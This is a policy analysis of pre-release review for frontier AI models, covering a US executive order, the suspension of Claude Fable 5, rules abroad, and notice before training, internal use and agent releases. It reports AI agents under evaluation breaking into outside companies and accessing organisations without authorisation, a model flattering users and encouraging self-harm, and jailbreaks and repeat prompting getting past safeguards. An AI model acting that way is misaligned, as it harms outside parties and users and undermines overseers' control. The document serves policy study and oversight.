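President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting other officials. The second was a voluntary framework with three steps:

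1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the order doesn't set how long the partners have it before public release. A covered model could reach the public two or three months after the government first saw it and still be within the limit, or much sooner, since 30 days is a maximum.

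The threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help somebody design a biological virus would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which helps explain the narrow focus. The order sets no standard that a model has to meet and doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a danger.

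A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order gives no reason for choosing 30.

Section 3 ends with the clause disclaiming any mandatory licence, but that clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

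### Why an order about foreigners shut Fable 5 for everyone

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

In the weeks before launch, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

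Then the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a statement by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. An official gave Axios a similar account, quoted by Transformer, of a failed attempt to get the company to pause.

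At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A service can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but this order depended on citizenship, so it applied to a student in Ohio on a temporary visa but not to an American in Paris. To be sure of complying by the deadline, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

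The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did this with an "is informed" letter. As Harvard Law Review explains, the bureau can privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says nobody had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model before. He adds that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

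An "is informed" letter changes the default for one product overnight. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 unless someone stopped them, but that evening the letter barred foreign nationals from using it until the Commerce Department approved.

### What the withdrawal accomplished

Anthropic and the government settled the matter in under three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique in the Amazon report, and it does so more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26, the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June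 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

An outsider's discovery therefore changed the product, but it is unclear whether the change prevented any harm. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not reduce what attackers could do, and L, the harm that waiting could prevent, was close to zero.

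Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but it named the models, so officials who had the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence. Officials also lifted the controls after a fix aimed mainly at one technique, which fits a narrow problem better than a cyber weapon in public hands.

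Officials didn't get the voluntary response they wanted (a in the earlier formula for s), but the power to block (b) worked within hours. It could work that fast because Fable 5 was a hosted release. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, copies made over the next three days would have stayed in circulation after the June 12 letter.

The dispute also showed how little agreement there was about what should count as a serious finding. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every attempt. It is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on four questions:

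- How much does it let an attacker do that existing tools don't?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A scale like this would make a waiting period work better, since reviewers could reserve their strongest response for findings that deserve it. But the developers writing the scale will have their own models judged by it, so a government would want to check the scale against its own tests before relying on it.

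Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. Its engineers would work with the officials, and the company would supply computing power for the tests. These commitments may stay important for longer than the classifier, because for later models they raise d, the chance that outsiders find a danger in time.

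### GPT-5.6 and the list of 20 companies

Two weeks after the Anthropic case, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed it at the White House in early June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman told staff on June 24 that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". Two White House offices had made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

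The limited release began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) explains that OpenAI had known it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. It said it was complying with the request because that seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

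OpenAI also thought the model was less dangerous than the request implied. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found bugs and some parts of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. The company had run automated attempts to break the safeguards for more than 700,000 GPU-hours, and outside experts continued trying during the limited release.

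CAISI tested the model for the government, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. By July 7, the company had what a source called a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and it released the model to everyone two days later. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

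That is correct as a statement of law, but in practice OpenAI held back a finished product for 13 days at officials' request, after they had already had access for a month. The whole process took about six weeks, longer than the 30 days in the executive order, and it ended before the framework was finished.

Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). Neither side has publicly described those changes, so they might have been important new safeguards or minor adjustments to a filter. CAISI's findings aren't public either. The review clearly affected who got the model and when, but outsiders can't tell whether it made the model safer.

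The two cases aren't independent. Anthropic declined a request, and the government shut down its best model the same week. OpenAI received its own request 12 days later and complied. The formula treats voluntary responses and blocking as independent, but a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's product will respond differently to a voluntary request.

### Rules that the White House keeps to itself

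An official confirmed on August 3 that the Trump administration's framework for evaluating AI models was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

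Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly through press reports based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. Protect Democracy collected these reports in its court filing. During a 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's own employees would have restricted access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The framework covers closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, but it apparently doesn't clearly define which abilities are advanced or what counts as a threat to national security.

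Restricting the employees' access reduces the risk that somebody steals or misuses the model during the review. But merger agencies and drug regulators get much of their influence from companies that revise their plans while they wait, and a developer can't easily repair a model that its engineers can barely use. How much the restriction hinders repairs would depend heavily on how strict it is in practice.

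The framework also excludes open-weight models, for which a month's warning would be most useful because the government can't stop them after release, as it did with the closed model Fable 5. Officials told the companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

This may be because many open-weight models come from foreign or smaller developers, who have less reason to volunteer. But an exemption based on how a developer releases its model also lets a company avoid review by publishing the weights.

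### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. In September, it agreed with the government to narrow its request. On October 30, the government still withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

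The government had to supply an index describing each record, and the index is informative in itself:

| Withheld records | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages | July 31 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security, seven pages | May 24 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model early | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

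The government says that releasing classified parts of these records could cause "grave damage to national security". That is in tension with what an official told Axios in August when explaining why the White House wouldn't publish the framework. The official suggested that the material was unclassified but said this was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone. The executive order calls for classifying the benchmarks but contains no similar instruction for the framework. A judge might accept the government's reasons, but as of early November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them.

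The government identified only the draft order as covering its legal authority for the reviews. A developer contesting a request to delay a model would therefore have very little legal reasoning to argue against.

The 28 messages show that the government was still clearing partners in mid-September, well after GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale, so at least one later model was probably under review or in a partner stage. They also show that the government chose partners from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. An organisation that wasn't already a customer of a large AI company would have struggled to get on a list.

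In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the executive order into effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing is a small tracking site, but ABC News also later described the agency as having stopped publishing research. CAISI had previously published more than 40 evaluations.

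OpenAI's blueprint for a waiting period without a veto depends on customers, insurers and others responding to published findings. Some findings have to stay private, though, and when only officials and the developer see a finding, its effect depends almost entirely on what officials do with it.

### The releases since August

No public record appears to show how long the government reviewed GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, or whether a review changed any of them. The best-documented delay among them was OpenAI's own. The company slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after deciding that the model might reach its "Critical" level of cyber ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On September 3, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days, and kept the strongest cyber abilities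 for a small group of trusted testers.

That is close to what officials had demanded for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI may have planned it with them. It may equally have chosen this independently, since a staged release is a sensible way to handle a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws. Companies have not complained publicly about reviews since August, which is weak evidence that the reviews have been short or uneventful. OpenAI complained openly in June when it had to wait, but companies may since have learned to raise their objections in private.

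With so few cases, any estimate of s is rough, but 0.8 seems reasonable for a cyber danger that officials take seriously in a hosted model. Officials got what they wanted both times, once by request and once by order, and they have strong reason to act on a danger to government systems. In the test's starting case, raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the maximum value of a wait from $15 million to $24 million.

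But we hear mainly about reviews that caused a dispute. If officials raised concerns about other models and then quietly dropped them, those cases would lower the estimate. The estimate also can't be applied to biological weapons or loss of control, which the executive order's threshold doesn't cover. For open-weight releases, s is barely relevant because the framework doesn't give reviewers access to the model.

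A high s also has a drawback, because the leverage that makes officials' real discoveries effective makes their mistakes equally effective. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, the withdrawal of Fable 5 was a false alarm, and the loss to the model's users belongs in c, the cost of the delay. An official who can get any model changed without publishing a reason will sometimes make mistakes that nobody corrects.

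### Reports and filings elsewhere

Governments outside Washington have written rules, most of which don't require developers to wait before releasing a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks companies that sign it to write a safety report on each model that poses "systemic risk", a category that the AI Act presumes to include models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The report covers the model's abilities, the developer's risk assessment and the safeguards. The developer must give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days to finish the full report if it supplies an interim one.

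Unlike a waiting period, the extension lets a developer release a model to the public three weeks before the regulator receives the full analysis. The AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a late report can still lead to action on a hosted one. The AI Office sees the full report and the public gets at most a summary, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the office's questions have led a developer to change anything. Some developers have released models later in Europe than elsewhere, but they have several possible reasons for doing so.

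China comes closest to an approval rule. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require any AI service offered to the public in China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice, a chatbot can't open to the general public until the regulator accepts its filing. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Several competitors opened theirs the same day.

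A regulator that can decline a filing has a very high s, but China's regulator is looking for different dangers. China's measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard tells companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the questions concern politics, discrimination and other forbidden content, so a model could pass and still be very good at attacking computer networks. The measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A company that only publishes weights for others to run therefore appears to fall outside them, a gap the American framework seems to share.

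California's SB 53 requires deployment reports, in which developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation such as failing to publish, but an alarming result in the report doesn't by itself require the developer to act. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027.

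| Rule | Trigger | Who receives the material | Length of wait | If nobody acts | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA judges that a closed model exceeds a classified cyber threshold | Federal officials, then selected partners | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; voluntary | The release goes ahead | Neither the framework nor the results |
| EU Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk goes on the EU market | The AI Office | None | The release goes ahead | A summary, if needed to deal with the risk |
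| China's interim measures | A public AI service could influence opinion | The Cyberspace Administration | No fixed length | The service stays barred | A list of accepted services |
| California's SB 53 | A developer deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model | The public | None | The release goes ahead | The report, with some redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California's | The public | None | The release goes ahead | The report |

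None of these rules guarantees the public any written information before a release. Amazon's researchers could object to Fable 5 because they had used it and the government was willing to listen to them. A university laboratory with the same finding might have waited a long time for an answer and would not have known which office ran the review.

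## When notice must come: training runs, internal use and agents

Even if that laboratory got a quick answer, its warning might come too late. Executive Order 14409 and the state laws mostly tie their deadlines to the day a model reaches people outside the company. By then, the company's own staff may have relied on it for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Thirty days' notice of that release would have come about five months after internal use began.

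Notice tied to a model's release can come too late, depending on the danger. Most criminals can't misuse a model until its release gives them access, so a month's notice before then may leave enough time to prepare for them. But that is too late if a spy has already stolen the weights, or if the model does damage while employees are using it before release.

### Notice before a training run

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a rule about training could become stricter over time. At first, a company would only have to tell the government that it planned a large run. As models became more capable, it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already write safety cases. Eventually, the notice rule might become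 an approval rule, with regulators having to approve each run in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments.

A company could try to train a model in secret. To make this harder, Belfield suggests letting only participating companies build up large stocks of advanced chips. Auditors could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an unreported run, and the auditor wouldn't need to see what it was computing. Belfield admits that the whole approach would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train frontier models with far fewer chips, or with chips spread over many sites.

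The United States briefly required companies to report large training runs, both ongoing and planned. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and also made companies report their security measures and safety test results. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a quarterly report that would cover any such run a company planned to start within six months. Neither measure required companies to wait before starting a run. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

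The EU's AI Act still requires early notice. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. The test depends mainly on computing power, which developers reserve long in advance, so they will often know before training ends whether a model will meet it. A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. Training may continue in the meantime, so the notice does not guarantee the Commission time to act.

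### Thirty days before the first dose

Medicine has the closest precedent for making somebody wait before starting an experiment. Before a company first tries a new drug in people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. It must then wait 30 days. The trial can begin after that unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", which blocks it until the company has dealt with the FDA's objections.

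FDA scientists found that the agency's drug centre put about 9% of the applications it received in 2013 on hold, three or four times the recent rate of second requests in merger review. The FDA can impose a hold without finding that a drug is dangerous, if the application lacks the information needed to judge the risk. A company that sends an incomplete application therefore delays its own trial. This would be worth copying, because an AI regulator could pause the notice period over a missing security plan without having to prove that the model would be harmful.

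Reviewing a plan can't rule out surprises. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received the first human doses of the antibody TGN1412, in a trial approved by the British regulator. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had appeared safe in animals. All six men had received the drug before the first fell ill. They all suffered organ failure but survived. European guidance later recommended leaving time between the first volunteers in such trials.

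AI developers can pause a training run at intervals to test the partly trained model. If the model is already much more capable than they predicted, they can stop the run early. A regulator reviewing a training plan could usefully ask when these pauses will happen and what result would end the run.

### What officials could learn from a plan

The FDA gets data about the drug itself, but before training there is no model to test. Developers instead train smaller models, measure how performance improves with more computing power, and extrapolate. These "scaling laws" predict a model's average success at guessing text fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting whether it will be able to design a virus or deceive its testers.

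At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) sets out what the companies could disclose before a run begins. The table lists the main items and some ways officials could use them.

| What the developer reports | What officials could do before training ends |
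|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reserve testers and secure computers |
| Planned computing operations | Check whether the run crosses a legal threshold |
| Training data, including any biological sequences | Prepare the right specialist tests |
| Expected abilities and risk level | Warn hospitals, banks or police |
| Location and security of the computers | Find weaknesses before there are weights to steal |
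| Who will test the model, and for how long | Object if the testers have too little time |

Comparing some of these answers can reveal errors. For example, a forecast of modest abilities would deserve questions if the plan also called for an enormous amount of computing. Belfield adds that companies already have nearly all of this information, so reporting it should cost little compared with the run itself.

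Publishing a notice could harm a company more than giving it confidentially to a regulator. Dates and computing power would give competitors clues about the company's costs and next release, and a detailed security plan would help thieves. Belfield proposes that a company state publicly whether its security meets its commitments but give the details only to its government. The paper leaves open whether to publish dates and computing power, because schools and employers would also benefit from early warning. Confidential notice to a regulator would provide most of the safety benefit even if that question remains unresolved.

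The earlier test for whether a wait is worthwhile gives very different results for security and for abilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that thieves will steal the weights from a poorly protected site and do $1 billion of harm. If inspectors have an 80% chance of spotting the weakness and a 90% chance of getting it fixed, their review is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $1 billion, or $36 million.

Now suppose the model also has a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability that could do the same amount of harm. Officials have only a 5% chance of predicting it from the plan, and half of such predictions change what happens. The developer could still prevent $900 million of the harm by stopping the run or withholding the finished model, so L is only $100 million. Waiting for this review is worth $125,000.

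These figures are invented, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if they changed considerably. It supports reviewing security before training and abilities mostly afterwards. The security review need not delay the run. If the developer gives notice six months ahead, as the 2024 proposal would often have required, inspectors can visit while engineers are still installing the chips.

### Choosing the trigger

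A developer can give notice before training only if it knows that the rule applies. A threshold based on computing power makes this possible, but one based on abilities, like the Warner bill's, can't work until there is a model to test.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger. If a developer finds a method that needs a tenth as many operations, it can train an equally capable model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>26</sup> and stay below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators can lower the threshold, but it would then also cover less capable models trained with the old method.

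OpenAI suggested a different yardstick on November 30, 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, p<sub>N</sub> to the N tokens that actually come next, then

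perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>.

A model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, meaning that its average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

A perplexity threshold would cover efficient developers that a computing threshold misses, because perplexity measures how well the trained model predicts text instead of how much computing was used to train it. Developers can also track it throughout a run. But everyone would have to test on the same text, which no model had seen in training, and correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

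Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He wrote that perplexity is also easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or using tools without making it better at predicting text. A developer close to a perplexity limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and use its remaining computing power for reinforcement learning.

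Kaplan's objection is a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone. It matters less if perplexity only triggers notice, because other triggers can serve as backups. A developer could be required to give first notice based on the computing power it plans to use, and to update that notice if perplexity drops unexpectedly during the run. Tests of the finished model could then determine whether the developer has to wait before using or releasing it.

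### When the company is the first user

Many people who worry about loss of control think most of the risk arises inside AI laboratories. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use can be more dangerous than a public product built on the same model. Companies often give their researchers versions trained to comply with any request. They may also let these models read private code, change experimental software and start training runs. If a public chatbot misbehaves, users and journalists may notice, but outsiders learn about an internal failure only if the company or a whistleblower tells them.

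The most consequential internal use of a model may be building the next one. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the U.S. government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation but thought it much less clear how much this would speed up AI development or what risks it would create.

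The claim that most risk is internal is plausible for loss of control and automated research. It is weaker for biological weapons and fraud, because releasing a model gives far more people the chance to misuse it. But the internal danger is real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into an outside company, before any release that could have started a notice period.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law also requires a review before extensive internal use, but this requirement is easier to avoid. As Kwon and Casper point out, the law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could treat months of heavy use as continued testing.

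The summaries describe what has already happened, so they don't give officials time to act before the use begins. The state also doesn't get the underlying test data and has no independent way to check a company's account. New York's similar law also requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models those companies are running.

A 2025 federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, would let officials demand a developer's code and weights. But its ban on deployment has the same gap for internal use as the Romney bill, and Kwon and Casper warn that officials might not know there was anything to demand.

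In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a more ambitious plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which defines deployment to include internal use. Developers that had trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in a year would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their research. The reports would include the share of their computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the results that a person had checked. If automation increased materially between reports, developers would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering it.

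DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that a group proposed a framework in October to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The framework adapts the reports that public companies file with the SEC.

Measuring computing power and human checks makes it harder for a company to rely on vague assurances. Four days is also much better than three months if research is speeding up, but the developer would still report the change after making it. The August plan relies on other powers to stop a danger, including an emergency order that would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. It also calls for a halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Without a deadline for settling the dispute, an ordinary technical disagreement could lead to an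 indefinite ban.

A September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". But a long wait before internal use would be hard to justify, because much of the worst behaviour appears only when staff give a model real work, as Anthropic found after its one-day review of Mythos Preview. A better rule would require notice when internal use begins and limit access to a small, closely monitored group for the first few weeks.

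The rule would also need a clearer starting point than "extensive" use. Granting a permission would work better, because it happens at a particular moment and leaves a computer record. A developer might have to give notice before allowing a new model to change training code, start a training run or act outside the company's network without a person's approval.

### The EU's research exemption

European law does not settle whether internal use counts. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

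Pistillo reads these exemptions narrowly, though a broad reading could exempt almost everything a laboratory does before release. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use", so a coding agent that employees rely on every day could qualify. The Act's preamble also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions as scientific, but not product development. Under that test, a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but one that helps build the company's next commercial product would not.

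A developer could still make a serious argument that its internal research tools are exempt. The preamble says the obligations on models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo's reading is more persuasive for a tool that writes much of the next product's code, but no court has settled the question.

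The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The requests concerned the July break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations within the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Fines could reach 3% of annual sales.

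The argument for the exemption is strongest for a model under evaluation, since nobody has put it on the market and perhaps nobody is using it for ordinary work. The exemption for testing doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines these as trials of a system's intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent escaping from a test. If the companies win this argument, Europe could punish a developer for harm from a released model but might have no power under the AI Act over the same harm a month before release. Legislators could avoid this by exempting research only while it stays contained.

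### Why stopping an agent is not enough

Suppose a company lets an agent buy parts, and the agent mistakenly orders from 400 suppliers before anyone notices. Switching it off prevents further orders, but 60 suppliers may already have shipped and the others may have turned away customers. The agent may also have created accounts, scheduled programs to run later or started other agents. These can keep working after it is switched off, so somebody has to find and stop each one.

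Whether an agent's actions can be undone depends mostly on what its owner has connected it to, so permissions are again a useful trigger for notice. A developer could give notice before first offering an agent that can spend money, contact strangers or change other people's systems without asking for approval.

The developer controls only some of these permissions. A customer can connect the same agent to a hospital's records or a company's bank account, and no regulator could handle a separate notice from every customer. For these uses, it may be better to delay the irreversible act than the product. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days to check for fraud. A bank could hold an unusually large payment from an agent until the agent's owner confirmed it. This would delay only the risky transaction, and the person reviewing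 it would know exactly what was about to happen.

### Products that keep changing

A wait before deploying an agent works best when the product stays the same afterwards, but many products change every week. If each update had to wait 30 days, the developer could still release one version a week by overlapping the waits. Each version would be a month old at release, and reviewers would be working on about four versions at a time and 52 a year. Such a rule would be wasteful for small changes, harmful for urgent security repairs and, as Ball warned, impossible for a model that learned continuously.

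Exempting small updates creates another problem, since many of them can add up to a large change. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single adjustment seemed important enough to report. Regulators should compare each version with the last one they reviewed, not with the version just before it. Suppose a model completes 20% of simulated attacks at its review, gains two percentage points each week, and must be reviewed again after gaining ten. Comparing it with the reviewed version would trigger a new review after five weeks, while comparing it with the previous week's version never would.

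Percentage points wouldn't capture every relevant change. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's Code of Practice also treats new tools, or more computing power while a model is running, as possible reasons to update a safety report. But the provider decides whether the change is material, and has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. A list of permissions that always require notice would give the provider less discretion.

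Since December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to authorise plans in advance for updating medical devices, including those that use AI. The maker specifies what it may change and how it will test the result, and can then make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could similarly agree with a regulator that it may repair security flaws and improve an agent's accuracy immediately, but must give notice and wait before giving the agent new powers. This would be harder for an agent than for a medical device, which usually has one job and a measurable error rate. An update meant to make an agent better at repairing software might also make it better at attacking it, so the developer would need to test for dangerous abilities even after changes the plan allowed.

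## How long a delay stays useful once weights can spread

The case for a waiting period is strongest before an open-weight release, because a developer can repair a hosted agent every week but can't recall weights it has published. The delay may still offer little protection, since users can remove most of the safeguards a developer might add while it waits, and another developer may publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

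### Safeguards that users can remove

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August. People were soon downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

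Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the work slow and expensive. Sometimes nobody needs to fine-tune anything. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past this, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

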